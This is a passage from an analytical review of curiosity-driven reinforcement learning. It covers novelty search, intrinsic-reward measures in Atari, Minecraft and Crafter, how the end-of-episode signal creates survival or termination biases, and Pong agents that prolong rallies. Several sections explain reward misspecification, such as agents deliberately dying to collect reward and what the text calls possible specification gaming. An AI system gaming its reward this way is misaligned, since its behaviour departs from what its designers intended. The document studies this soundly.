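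With two walls removed, the hard maze opened onto a large empty area. Robots could keep finishing in new places outside without learning anything about the maze, and novelty search did not do significantly better than goal-driven search. Lehman and Stanley concluded that, at least in some tasks, novelty search needs a world that limits the possible behaviors.

Lehman and Stanley also tested whether a more detailed description of behavior would overwhelm the search with trivial differences. Recording the robot's position 200 times per trial, instead of only at the end, did not significantly change performance in the enclosed hard maze. They attributed this partly to their learning method, NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually enlarges them, so simple behaviors tend to come first. The networks in the curiosity experiments have a fixed size and no such built-in order. That order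 may not be essential, though, because Lehman and Stanley cite Mouret's 2009 replication of the maze result, which did not start from minimal networks.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

If seeking novelty advances games because designers built a curriculum into them, a curious agent should become much less competent in a world that nobody arranged for a player. If running out of simple ways to do something new is enough to make an agent competent, it should become competent wherever those ways run out and not where they remain, even in a well-designed game.

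The robot simulations in the August study come closest to worlds without a curriculum. The simulated ant developed a walking-like movement even though its simulator does not introduce walking in stages. For the juggling task, Burda and colleagues removed one paddle from a simulated Pong table and added a second ball. The agent learned to intercept and hit the balls that came into its area. These results favor the idea that simple behaviors eventually stop being novel, although people had built the ant's body and set up the table, and the agent could do little at the table besides hit balls.

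The walking robot is stronger evidence, because Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with a search that rewarded distance. But they measured novelty by the robot's position, and the robot soon ran out of new positions close to the start, so rewarding novelty also favored going farther. A reward for new combinations of joint angles might have produced many different movements that didn't take the robot far.

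Lehman and Stanley built their mazes to mislead a search that heads for the goal, so the success of novelty search there counts against the idea that a world has to guide the learner. But removing two walls cut the success rate from 39 in 40 to 5 in 100, so the world did have to limit the easy ways of being different. Video game designers impose such limits with walls, locked doors and the edges of the screen, whether or not they are thinking about curiosity. Running out of simple behaviors is therefore probably the more general cause of progress, and good design is one way to bring it about.

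A more direct test would compare Mario's levels with computer-generated ones that have equally difficult obstacles in a random order. If the designers' order matters, the agent should not get nearly as far in the random levels. Another test would keep the original levels but add a meadow beside the starting point, where the scenery is easy to reach and never repeats. If the curriculum alone is enough, the agent should still set off through the level, but if simple novelty has to run out before the agent advances, it should stay in the meadow. Burda and colleagues did not run either test.

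### Why the match can fail

Burda and colleagues' agents did worse than random play in Ice Hockey and Atlantis. They left open whether this was because the score in these games has little to do with exploring or because the agents explored badly. One way to find out is to test an agent that explores better. Its score should rise if bad exploration was the problem and stay low if exploring has little to do with the score.

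Santana and colleagues' curiosity-only agent later reached a high score in Atlantis, even though the player's guns stay in one place and shooting down a ship doesn't open up any new territory. Apparently an agent that defends the city well does get to see something new. A curious agent might still get more prediction error from watching the city fall than from defending it, but the high score counts against that conjecture.

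In Ice Hockey, the reason may be that the score goes up when the player's team scores and down when the other team does. Either kind of goal interrupts play and leads to another face-off, so both may be about equally hard for the forward model to predict. If conceding a goal is easier than scoring one, an agent that seeks out both will fall behind. This is also conjecture, since Burda and colleagues did not analyze how the agent lost.

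An agent that scores clearly below random play must have learned something that lowers its score. Poor exploration alone would not fully explain the result, because a random player explores badly too. The agent may be drawn to events that lose points, or it may just have a narrow habit, such as staying in one corner, that happens to score lower than pressing buttons at random.

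## How closely novelty matches score and human play

If novelty tracks progress in games that people design, agents that see more new things should also score more. Score curves and videos can't test this well because they don't measure how much novelty an agent found. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) recorded several agents in four games, then calculated how varied each agent's experience was, how much it scored and how closely its play resembled a person's.

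### Seven agents in four games

The games were Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge, Seaquest (in which a submarine fights off sharks and rescues divers) and a Minecraft task in which the player chops trees for wood. Of the seven agents, one pressed buttons at random, one (the no-op agent) did nothing, and one used PPO to learn from the score alone. The other four used the ICM or RND curiosity reward, alone or together with the score.

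Each agent played 100 million frames of each Atari game. Minecraft runs more slowly, so five agents played 12 million frames each, and the researchers left out the two ICM agents. That made 26 agent-game pairs and 2.1 billion steps in all.

To compare images, Matusch and colleagues shrank each one to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They then counted how often each image and action led to each following image, and calculated three intrinsic measures from the counts:

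- Input entropy measures how widely and evenly an agent's experience spreads over different images. The formula is −Σ p(x) ln p(x), where p(x) is the share of time the agent saw image x. Four images seen equally often give 1.39. If one of them takes up 97% of the time and the others 1% each, the result is only 0.17.
- Information gain measures how much the agent's experience could teach it about the game's rules. The calculation starts with no preference about which image will follow a given image and action, and measures how much uncertainty the observed transitions remove. Repeats of the same transition don't count.
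- Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions influence what it sees next. It is the uncertainty about which action the agent took, given the image before it, minus the uncertainty that remains once the next image is known. Two buttons used equally often give 0.69 if they always lead to different images, and 0 if they always lead to the same one.

Input entropy is the closest of these to a novelty reward. It is the average of −ln p(x), which is large for rare images and which some curiosity methods use as the reward.

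To measure how similar the agent's play was to human play, the researchers used existing recordings of people playing the same games. They divided the number of different images that both the agent and the people saw by the number that either saw.

### Scores and variety

Across all 26 pairs, input entropy correlated at 0.54 with the score and 0.89 with human similarity. The figures were 0.49 and 0.79 for information gain, and 0.41 and 0.66 for empowerment. The score correlated at 0.67 with human similarity. Matusch and colleagues concluded that intrinsic measures may be a better target than the score for making an agent play like a person.

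The three intrinsic measures' correlations with score varied greatly between games. They ranged from 0.48 to 0.91 in Breakout and from 0.59 to 0.98 in Minecraft, but only from 0.22 to 0.61 in Seaquest and from 0.00 to 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge.

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0.007 | 0.155 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
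| ICM alone | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0 | not tested |
| RND alone | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.216 | 0.0013 |
| PPO, score alone | 0.058 | 0.764 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| ICM and score | 0.130 | 1.738 | 1.062 | not tested |
| RND and score | 0.074 | 1.099 | 4.237 | 0.0011 |

In Breakout, both curiosity-only agents had higher average scores over the whole of training than the agent trained on the score. Averaging this way gives an agent that learned early an advantage over one that became equally good later. Even so, the result fits the idea that hitting bricks is the main way to see something new in this game.

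Seaquest is the clearest counterexample. The RND-only agent had the highest input entropy of all seven agents there, yet it scored slightly less than random play and less than a fifth as much as PPO, whose input entropy was barely above random play's. Sharks and divers keep appearing at random from the sides of the screen, so a player can probably keep seeing new arrangements of them without rescuing anyone.

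Curiosity helped in Montezuma's Revenge despite the low correlations. PPO did no better than random play, while RND scored about 700 times as many points without ever receiving the score as a reward. But adding the score to RND's reward raised its points another twentyfold, while its input entropy fell from 8.4 to 7.5. The ICM-only agent had the highest empowerment and the second-highest input entropy, but it scored no points. Some search for novelty seems necessary to find the points in this game, but more variety beyond that doesn't bring more points.

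### How far to trust the correlations

Each correlation within a game rests on seven agents, or five in Minecraft. Matusch and colleagues noted that these correlations are not statistically significant and offered them only for exploration. One of the agents also has a large influence on many of them. The no-op agent has the lowest value on nearly every measure, which by itself can make two measures appear to rise together. The values in the paper's appendix are enough to recalculate the correlations for input entropy without it:

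| Game | With score, all agents | With score, without no-op | With human similarity, all agents | With human similarity, without no-op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Seaquest | 0.28 | −0.13 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

Six agents are too few to establish that the true correlation is negative anywhere. But in Montezuma's Revenge, nearly all of the apparent match between variety and human play arises because an agent that does nothing doesn't resemble a person. In Minecraft, the other four agents scored almost the same, so the correlation of 0.98 between input entropy and score reflects little more than the zero score of doing nothing. The link with score is convincing only in Breakout.

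The tiny images also cause problems. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy. Matusch and colleagues attributed this to the camera, because turning it at random produces many images that look different even if the player stays in place. An 8 by 8 image can also hide a small but important object, such as a key.

The human recordings contain about 250,000 frames for each Atari game, compared with 100 million for each agent. Partly for this reason, no agent's similarity to human play was above 0.035 out of a maximum of 1. The researchers also didn't know what instructions the players had received, and people told to get a high score would play differently from people told to explore.

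The correlations also depend on the formula for information gain. When Matusch and colleagues counted repeated transitions in full, information gain's correlation with the score changed from 0.49 to −0.44, and its correlation with human similarity changed from 0.79 to −0.36. Two other versions, which gave repeats less and less weight, produced results consistent with the main one.

### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

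Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the player has to find food and water, sleep, fight off monsters and build tools. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced it with a list of 22 achievements. Some form a long chain: collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. Others, such as drinking water, are available from the start. The game also creates a new map for every episode.

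Hafner trained RND agents there for a million steps without the game's reward. They drank water in 52% of episodes, against 9% for random play, and collected wood in 50%, against 24%. They occasionally even collected coal. But they planted saplings in only 21% of episodes, against 45% for random play, and woke up after sleeping in 8%, against 94%. Agents see little while asleep, which may explain the last figure, though Hafner did not test this.

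The RND agents scored slightly higher than random play on one measure and lower on another. On Hafner's overall score, which gives extra weight to rare achievements, RND reached 2.0%, random play 1.6% and human experts 50.5%. On the game's own reward, which counts achievements and changes in health, the RND agents averaged 0.7 per episode near the end of training and random play averaged 2.1, though both averages varied widely.

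In the 2025 study *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played a slightly easier version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes. They learned the controls from a video, but the researchers gave them no goal and showed them no score. One kind of curiosity agent received rewards for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar situations, and the other for the variety of situations it reached.

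The adults did better than both kinds of curiosity agent on all five measures of exploration, which covered achievements and how much of the map a player visited. The agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar results. But 79% of the adults and 92% of the children had played video games, and more than half of each group had played Minecraft, so the gap reflects what people already knew as well as how they explored.

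Among both adults and children, players with higher entropy and empowerment made more progress through the achievements. Information gain was not consistently linked to progress. The researchers suggested that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions in Crafter have no effect. In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then leveled off, while empowerment rose steadily. The researchers took this to mean that variety may be a useful guide early on, and control over the world a better one later.

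The researchers' definitions explain part of this pattern. They described each situation by what the player was facing and carrying and whether food, water or another status level had just gone up, and they left out movement. Making a tool changes what the player is carrying, so it produces a new situation almost automatically, and entropy measured this way has to rise somewhat with achievements. Their empowerment figure is a sum over situations, so it tends to grow as a player tries more things. Their information gain is an average per step, whereas Matusch and colleagues used a lifetime total, so the two results for information gain don't directly contradict each other.

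The correlations also don't show that people were looking for novelty, since a player who sets out to build a pickaxe will see new things on the way. The study has some evidence that goals played a part. Among ten children who talked to themselves while playing, those who more often voiced a goal, such as needing meat, unlocked more achievements per episode (a correlation of 0.8). The researchers called this evidence preliminary.

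In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded agents for reaching situations from which the future was hard to predict. Their model learns to match a situation and action with the situations that come later, and the reward is high when the match is weak. In Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter, agents with this reward and no other unlocked more achievements than agents using RND, ICM or a third curiosity method. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that looking ahead helps because it favors situations that open up many possibilities. A newly built table looks less novel than an unfamiliar stretch of forest, but it gives the agent more new things to do.

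### Longer games and tasks with objects

Ashok and colleagues said in September 2026 that curiosity alone cannot clear Game Boy games, which take many hours to finish. This was a judgment, because their curiosity agents never attempted a full game. The agents started from saved points and played episodes of at most 30 button presses, which is less than ten seconds of play. The paper also describes failed attempts to play two fan-made Pokémon games from the beginning, but a language model controlled the agent in those.

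Pokémon Red gives good reason to expect the judgment to hold. Guards block the way into one city until the player brings them a drink from a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another city. Buying the drink produces a new line of text, but so does buying anything else. A reward for new screens gives the agent no reason to carry that item to the guards, and the new city behind them is too far away to reach by accident.

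Over short stretches, curiosity led agents to useful discoveries, such as how to place bombs in Bomberman and use particular attacks in Pokémon. Ashok and colleagues had a language model study the most novel moments and write a guide to each game. A second agent, running on the same model, consulted the guides while attempting set tasks. Novel moments were evidently not always worth learning from, since the guides raised the agent's average success rate only from 40.7% to 41.5%. Its success rate rose from 72% to 88% in Bomberman Pocket, but fell by about a quarter or more of its original value in both Deja Vu detective games.

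Guo and colleagues tested BYOL-Explore on DM-HARD-8, a set of eight 3-D tasks that are shorter but demand more precise actions. In each task, the agent has to use objects in the right order to reach a large apple, the only source of reward. The shapes, colors and positions of the objects change every time. The curiosity-only agent made some progress on just two tasks. With the task reward added, the same method did well on five and beat the average human on four.

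A low score here doesn't prove that the curiosity-only agent explored badly, since it could have handled the objects in hundreds of new ways without touching the apple. Guo and colleagues found it hard to judge what the agent was doing, and they attributed its low scores to rewards being much rarer than in Atari.

Curiosity did not work well on the eight tasks, even though people designed all of them and each has a fixed order of steps with a goal at the end. Human design is not enough to make novelty a guide to progress. Curiosity works better in Breakout, where a player who stops hitting bricks soon runs out of new things to see. In Seaquest, Crafter and the object tasks, a player can find plenty of novelty without making progress. Novelty therefore tracks progress only when the world limits the other ways of finding something new, which is the same condition that novelty search needs in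 Lehman and Stanley's mazes.

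## Why the agents avoid dying without a penalty for death

The curiosity-only agents of 2018 generally avoided dying, even though their reward had no term for death. Curiosity can explain this, since a player usually has to stay alive to see anything new. But an agent can also learn to survive without curiosity, because most learning algorithms receive a signal when a game ends, and that signal can turn almost any positive reward into a reward for staying alive.

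### How the end-of-episode signal leaks the task

Along with each observation, a game normally sends the learning algorithm a signal, often called "done", that shows whether the episode has ended. The algorithm needs it to estimate returns. After an ordinary step, the estimate is

r + γV(next situation)

where r is the reward for that step and V is the value function. When the signal reports the end of an episode, the algorithm drops the second term, because the episode can't bring any more reward. This is episodic return. It makes death worth exactly 0, even if nobody chose that number.

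Whether 0 is good or bad depends on what the agent could earn by staying alive. Suppose the reward is +1 for every step, whatever the agent does, and γ is 0.99. Surviving for another 100 steps gives a return of about 63, and surviving indefinitely gives 100, so postponing death raises the return. Burda and colleagues pointed out in the August 2018 study that this reward is enough for a high score in some Atari games. In Breakout, the player loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle, so an agent that stays alive for a long time also hits a lot of bricks.

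If the reward is −1 per step instead, surviving indefinitely gives a return of −100 and dying on the next step gives a return of −1, so the agent learns to end the episode as quickly as it can.

The curiosity reward is a squared prediction error, so it is never negative. When the return counts only rewards up to the end of the episode, an agent can therefore collect more by staying alive, and it might learn to dodge enemies even if its prediction errors had nothing to do with novelty. Burda and colleagues wrote that earlier experiments without extrinsic reward had neglected this problem.

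The effect comes from adding a constant to the reward. If every step pays an extra amount c, a life of n more steps gains

c(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

If episodes never end, adding a constant c to every reward changes every policy's return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so the policies' ranking stays the same. If death ends the episode, longer lives gain more when c is positive and lose more when it is negative.

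*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a version of this for an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a value above zero, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it has one. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst outcome into the best, even if the agent has no explicit representation of death.

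The proof covers agents that no computer could run, but the arithmetic is the same for an Atari agent. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested negative rewards as a safety measure, so that an agent would shut itself down once it was capable enough to find a way. They also warned that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that an agent can earn reward just for staying alive in imitation learning, where the reward is meant to be for behaving like an expert. A network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and a common reward formula is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. The researchers replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that always gave 0.5, so the reward was a constant 0.69 per step and contained no information about the expert. On Hopper,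 a simulated one-legged robot, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent that learned by copying the expert's recorded actions.

The same formula hurt performance in tasks where the agent should finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. Finishing would have cut off the reward, and the agent failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations. Another common formula gives mostly negative rewards early in training, and Kostrikov and colleagues reported that agents using it often learned to end their episodes early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two effects survival bias and termination bias.

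Kostrikov and colleagues kept the end-of-episode signal but had the algorithm learn a reward for what comes after the episode, so death was no longer worth 0 by default. Burda and colleagues removed the signal instead.

### Death as one more transition

In the August 2018 study, the learning algorithm received no signal that a game was over. As OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* explains, the method requires only the next observation from the environment. When the agent dies, that observation is the opening screen of a new game, and the algorithm adds the screen's discounted value as it would for any other. A return calculated this way is called non-episodic. Burda and colleagues described death in this setting as one more transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

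The sign of the reward no longer matters, because adding a constant to the reward at every step raises the value of all policies equally. An agent that received +1 per step would earn the same return from a long game as from a short one. A curious agent can still earn more from a long game, because some parts of a game produce larger prediction errors than others.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the cost of death can be. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent has reached fresh ground, where every step pays 1. Playing on is worth

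1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

If the agent dies, it has to cross 200 steps of familiar ground, which pay only 0.1 each, before it gets back to where the reward is 1. The value of a restart is

0.1 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) / 0.01 + 0.99²⁰⁰ × 100 ≈ 8.7 + 13.4 ≈ 22

Death therefore lowers the agent's discounted return by about 78, even though no step has a negative reward. Most of the loss comes from the delay, since discounting reduces the value of unexplored territory from 100 to 13.4 when it is 200 steps away.

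If the agent is stuck in a dead end where each step gives a reward of 0.05, its return from playing on is only 5, so dying increases its return by about 17. With episodic return, dying would never increase the return, because death is worth 0 and even a dead end is worth more than that.

| Where the agent is | Reward per step | Value of playing on | Value of dying, non-episodic | Value of dying, episodic |
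|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh ground | 1 | 100 | 22 | 0 |
| Partly familiar ground | 0.3 | 30 | 22 | 0 |
| Dead end | 0.05 | 5 | 22 | 0 |

How much the agent loses by dying also depends on how far it has progressed. If it has to repeat only 20 familiar steps from the opening screen to reach something new, a restart is worth about 84 and the loss is only 16. A curious agent should therefore be more careful far into a game than near its start.

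Dying can be surprising too, and the RND agent's reward did spike when it lost a life in Montezuma's Revenge. In the example, though, the surprise of dying in new territory would have to give a reward of about 78, as much as 78 steps of exploring, to make up for the restart. That reward would also shrink each time the agent died in a similar way.

The example assumes that the reward for fresh ground stays constant. In training, that reward falls as the forward model learns, so 100 is too high for any place the agent visits often. The reward for familiar ground falls as well. Once the whole game is equally predictable, the agent loses almost no reward by restarting, so it has little reason to avoid it.

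Burda and colleagues reported that their agents avoided dying. They gave the same explanation, that death returns the agent to an area it has seen many times and can predict well, such as the full wall of bricks in Breakout. Removing the signal rules out the simple survival bonus as the cause, but it doesn't by itself show that the agents are avoiding the familiar restart, because the researchers did not change where the games restarted.

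A curious agent still loses by dying partly because the people who made the games decided to send a player who dies back to the beginning. If each death led to unexplored territory instead, the agent would lose nothing by dying, and it would gain if the area it left was already partly familiar.

### When a risk is worth taking

The two kinds of return also lead to different decisions about risk. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues gave the example of Alice, who is playing a video game and suspects that a difficult maneuver leads to a secret room. Finding the room would satisfy her curiosity, but she will probably fail and get a game over. For a human player, the real drawback of failing is having to replay the opening, which is less interesting the second time. If Alice were an agent with episodic return, her future reward after a game over would be exactly zero, so she might be too cautious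 to try.

The table's numbers show how much more cautious episodic return makes Alice. Suppose she is on partly familiar ground, where playing on is worth 30, and the secret room is worth 100. With episodic return, the maneuver is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 30%. With non-episodic return, a chance of just over 10% is enough, because failure still leaves her with 22.

As the example would predict, the non-episodic agents did better in the curiosity-only experiment on Montezuma's Revenge. Greater willingness to take risks is a plausible explanation, but Burda and colleagues did not observe it directly. They measured rooms and scores, not how often the agents attempted something dangerous.

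The discount factor also affects how much an agent loses by dying. With γ at 0.999 instead of 0.99, fresh ground in the earlier example is worth 1,000 and a restart about 837, so death reduces the agent's expected return by 16% instead of 78%. This may be another reason, besides the longer horizon, why the agents with a discount factor of 0.999 explored the most rooms. However, when the researchers added the game's score to the reward, raising the discount factor for curiosity from 0.99 to 0.999 made the results worse.

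"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" does not recommend non-episodic return for the game score, because an agent could collect some points near the start, get a game over on purpose, and repeat this forever. Curiosity is less vulnerable to this strategy because a repeated discovery stops earning reward.

Burda and colleagues combined both kinds of return by training two value functions and adding their estimates. One predicted the score up to game over, and the other predicted the curiosity reward past game over and into the next game. The resulting agent found more rooms than an agent with episodic return for both rewards, although their average scores were similar. The gap in rooms was smaller than in the curiosity-only experiment. The researchers thought this was probably because the score preserved useful behaviors.

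The end-of-episode signal is also easy to get wrong. OpenAI described a bug that set an array to zero, which made the algorithm keep counting the score past game over. The team found it only after wondering why the value function for the score looked periodic. Fixing such bugs noticeably improved the agent's results.

Guo and colleagues noted that non-episodic return makes exploration easier because the agent is "less risk-averse". BYOL-Explore beat RND's published room count even with episodic return, so a better curiosity method can make up for the agent's caution about death, at least in this game.

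But the episodic setting makes their agent's survival harder to interpret. BYOL-Explore's reward is never negative, so when rewards stop counting at game over, the agent has some incentive to survive even if survival leads to nothing new. This incentive is weaker than a fixed bonus would be, because the method sets below-average prediction errors to zero. The number of rooms the agent visits is still good evidence of exploration, since it could stay alive without leaving the first room.

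### Survival by avoiding surprise

If survival were a sign of curiosity, an agent with the opposite reward should be careless about dying. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose reward was higher the less surprising their situation was. The reward for a situation s is

r(s) = log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that a model assigns to s, based on what the agent has seen so far in the current episode. Familiar situations have a high probability and earn more.

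In Tetris, the model tracks how often each square of the board has been full. If a square has been empty 90% of the time, finding it empty again contributes log 0.9, or about −0.1, to the reward. Finding it full contributes log 0.1, or about −2.3. An agent can keep the squares predictable by clearing rows before the blocks pile up.

The board was 4 squares wide and 10 high, and each piece was made of three squares. After 3,000 rounds of training, the surprise-avoiding agent played almost perfectly and did not die. It did as well as an agent whose reward was −1 for losing the game and 0 otherwise. Agents with the ICM or RND curiosity reward built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and their results got worse during training.

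The results were similar in two Doom scenarios in which enemies throw fireballs at the player. The surprise-avoiding agent learned to dodge them, because explosions are unusual, while the curious agents took more damage as training went on. Simulated humanoid robots rewarded for avoiding surprise learned to keep their balance.

However, these agents did not avoid death at first. In an appendix, Berseth and colleagues reported that the Doom agents learned to end their episodes as soon as possible, because dying returned them to a similar starting scene. The researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent could quickly lose by stacking its pieces into a single tower, so the researchers cleared the board after each loss and let the episode continue.

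Berseth and colleagues attributed the early deaths to how predictable the starting scene and the single tower were. In Tetris, the sign of the reward could also have caused them. The reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so if death ends the episode and is worth 0, a short game gives a higher return than a long one. Whatever the cause, the agents learned to avoid danger only after the researchers made it impossible to end an episode by dying. The Doom agent, for example, learned to dodge fireballs that could not kill it.

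A predictable restart therefore discourages a curious agent from dying but encourages a surprise-avoiding agent to die.

The two rewards can work together because SMiRL measures surprise against the current episode, while ICM and RND measure it against what they have learned from everything the agent has met in training. An agent can explore across many episodes to find a place where it will meet few surprises. Berseth and colleagues tested this in a maze with pursuing enemies and a safe room behind doors that moved between episodes. The surprise-avoiding agent did not explore well enough to reach the safe room until the researchers added a reward for visiting new locations. It then accepted more surprise while searching for the doors, which led to less surprise later.

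Whether rewarding an agent for seeking surprise or for avoiding it produces competent play depends on what happens when the agent does nothing useful. In Tetris, blocks keep falling whether or not the player places them well, so keeping the board predictable takes skill. If nothing in a game changes until the player acts, the agent can avoid surprise by doing nothing.

Berseth and colleagues measured this difference by comparing how varied an agent's situations were under each reward and under random play. In Tetris, avoiding surprise lowered their estimate of entropy by 11.9 compared with random play, while the RND reward raised it by only 1.5. In Berzerk, an Atari game, avoiding surprise lowered it by 2.9 and RND raised it by 17.2. They expected surprise avoidance to do poorly in most Atari games because those games lacked the pattern found in Tetris.

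*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) shows the same contrast in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to catch butterflies that move at random. Avoiding surprise suits this task, while an agent rewarded for prediction error chases the random motion. In the other, the agent has to find the exit of a maze where nothing else moves, so a surprise-avoiding agent can avoid surprise by standing still.

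### What survival reveals about an agent's objective

An agent that stays alive may be rewarded for novelty, for predictability, or by a constant amount regardless of what it does. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2023) tested wrong rewards on agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience instead of playing for themselves. On many standard datasets, these agents learned safe and effective behavior when every reward was zero, and even when the rewards were the negatives of the true ones.

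Li traced this to the learning algorithms, which are pessimistic about anything the recordings don't cover. This gives the agent an incentive to stay close to the recorded behavior over the long term, which keeps it safe when the recordings consist mostly of safe behavior. This explanation doesn't apply to the 2018 agents, which collected their own experience, but it shows that a learning algorithm and its data can lead an agent to survive even when the reward doesn't encourage it.

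Changing what happens after death would reveal more about why an agent avoids dying than watching it survive. Three agents might all avoid dying in the same game: one with a constant reward and episodic return, one with a curiosity reward and non-episodic return, and one that avoids surprise and cannot end its episode by dying. If the game began to restart in an unfamiliar place after each death, the constant-reward agent would have as much reason to survive as before, the curious agent would have less, and the surprise-avoiding agent would have more. The three would then behave differently, though this would not settle whether any of their behavior counts as a drive to survive.

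## Prolonging rallies instead of winning

In Breakout, an agent that keeps the ball in play also scores, so we can't tell from a rising score whether its reward favors keeping the ball in play or scoring. We can tell the two apart in Pong, where each side moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball back and scores when the other side misses. The first to 21 points wins. A player can keep the ball going for a long time without winning, or win quickly with shots the other side can't reach.

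### Against the built-in opponent

The curiosity-only Pong agent played against the game's built-in opponent, which follows a fixed program. The agent's games kept getting longer while its returns leveled off. Burda and colleagues concluded that it was maximizing the number of bounces rather than its score. OpenAI wrote that the agent "tried to prolong the game rather than win".

Longer episodes alone would not show that an agent is prolonging rallies, because a game also lasts longer when it contains more points. The return in Pong is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and the winner always has 21, so a game with return R contains 42 − |R| points, from 21 in a shutout to 41 in a 21–20 game. An agent that at first loses every point and then makes the match closer will play longer games even if its rallies stay short. If the return stops changing while the agent keeps losing, the number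 of points stops changing too, and any further increase in episode length has to come from more time per point.

However, in the appendix where they draw their conclusion, Burda and colleagues plot the agent's best returns next to its average episode lengths. The best return can stay flat while the typical game gets closer, so closer games may explain part of the increase in episode length.

In *Mega-Reward* (2019), Song and colleagues trained agents on intrinsic reward alone for 80 million steps, covered the score on the screen, and averaged the agents' scores over the last 50 games. *Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity* (2022) provides figures for comparison from agents trained for 100 million steps, including one for an agent that received the score as well as a curiosity reward.

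| Player | Average return in one-player Pong |
|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 |
| RND alone | −17.4 |
| Prediction-error curiosity alone | −8.2 |
| Human | 14.6 |
| ICM curiosity and score | 20.1 |

A return of −8.2 corresponds to losing by about 21 to 13, so the curiosity-only agent was much better than random play at returning the ball. An agent rewarded for both the score and a similar form of curiosity won by about 21 to 1, so curiosity doesn't prevent an agent from learning to win. The comparison is approximate because the two papers used different setups, and Song and colleagues also gave all their agents an extra input that marked which parts of the screen the agent controlled.

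An agent that never missed would not lose, though, because every rally that ended would end with a miss by the opponent. The negative return means that the agent missed more often than its opponent. The scores are consistent with the agent sending back easy balls to keep the rally going, but also with it being too inaccurate to do anything else.

### What a point is worth to each kind of player

The curiosity reward gives an agent a reason to keep the ball in play but no reason to win the point. The likely mechanism has four steps:

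1. The ball's path after a hit depends on exactly how it meets the paddle, so the forward model often mispredicts it. Each hit leads to more prediction errors, and therefore to more reward.
2. The ball speeds up during a long exchange. The agent sees a fast ball only in rallies that have already lasted a while, so these positions stay unfamiliar for longer.
3. When either side misses, the ball leaves the screen and the next point begins with a serve, which the agent has seen at every earlier point.
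4. The value function learns to expect less reward when a miss is likely, and PPO makes the paddle movements that prevent a miss more probable.

A long rally is like the corridor of locked doors because the agent reaches the later parts less often than the earlier ones. After each point the agent has to start again, which sets it back as a restart does in other games, but by less.

The third step is the same whichever side misses, and this is where the two kinds of player differ:

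| Event | Player trained on the score | Curiosity-only player |
|---|---|---|
| It wins the point | +1 | A familiar serve |
| It loses the point | −1 | A familiar serve |
| The ball stays in play | 0, with a chance of +1 or −1 later | More prediction errors |

A player trained on the score should take a risky shot if it is likely enough to win the point. For a player trained only on curiosity, a winning shot ends the rally just as a miss would. It still has a reason to defend, because defending keeps the rally going. This also improves its score, until further gains depend on attacking.

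The score display is a possible exception. OpenAI noted that a change in the score is rewarding only if it appears on the screen and is hard to predict. In Pong, the score always goes up by one after a miss, which a forward model can learn. A score the agent has never reached might still add a little reward.

Song and colleagues pointed out a more general problem with judging these agents by score. If someone reversed a game's scoring, an agent that had done well on intrinsic reward alone would probably do worse than random play. In Pong with the score covered, reversing who gets the point would not change the curiosity-only agent's training. Whether its long rallies count as specification gaming depends on whether anyone intended curiosity as a proxy for winning.

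### One network playing both sides

Burda and colleagues wondered how much of their agents' skill came from playing against an opponent with a fixed strategy, so they also trained a curious agent on both sides of two-player Pong. The two players shared the early layers of one network, which then chose an action for each paddle. In *wrappers.py*, from the study's published code, each player has six choices, which makes 36 joint actions. The code also replaces the game's reward with zero.

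The forward model receives both paddles' actions, so most of the remaining difficulty is probably in predicting the ball. Against the built-in opponent, the forward model also has to learn how the other paddle behaves.

The score is meaningless in this experiment because the network plays both sides, so its wins and losses cancel out. Burda and colleagues used the length of the episodes instead, and reported that the network learned to play more and longer rallies.

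The rallies eventually became so long that they broke the Atari emulator, the program that runs the game. After a certain number of steps, it began cycling randomly through background colors and stopped responding to the agent's actions. The policy, which had learned from screens with ordinary colors, broke down too. The curve for episode length jumps at this point because of the fault, so only the gradual rise before the jump is evidence of better play.

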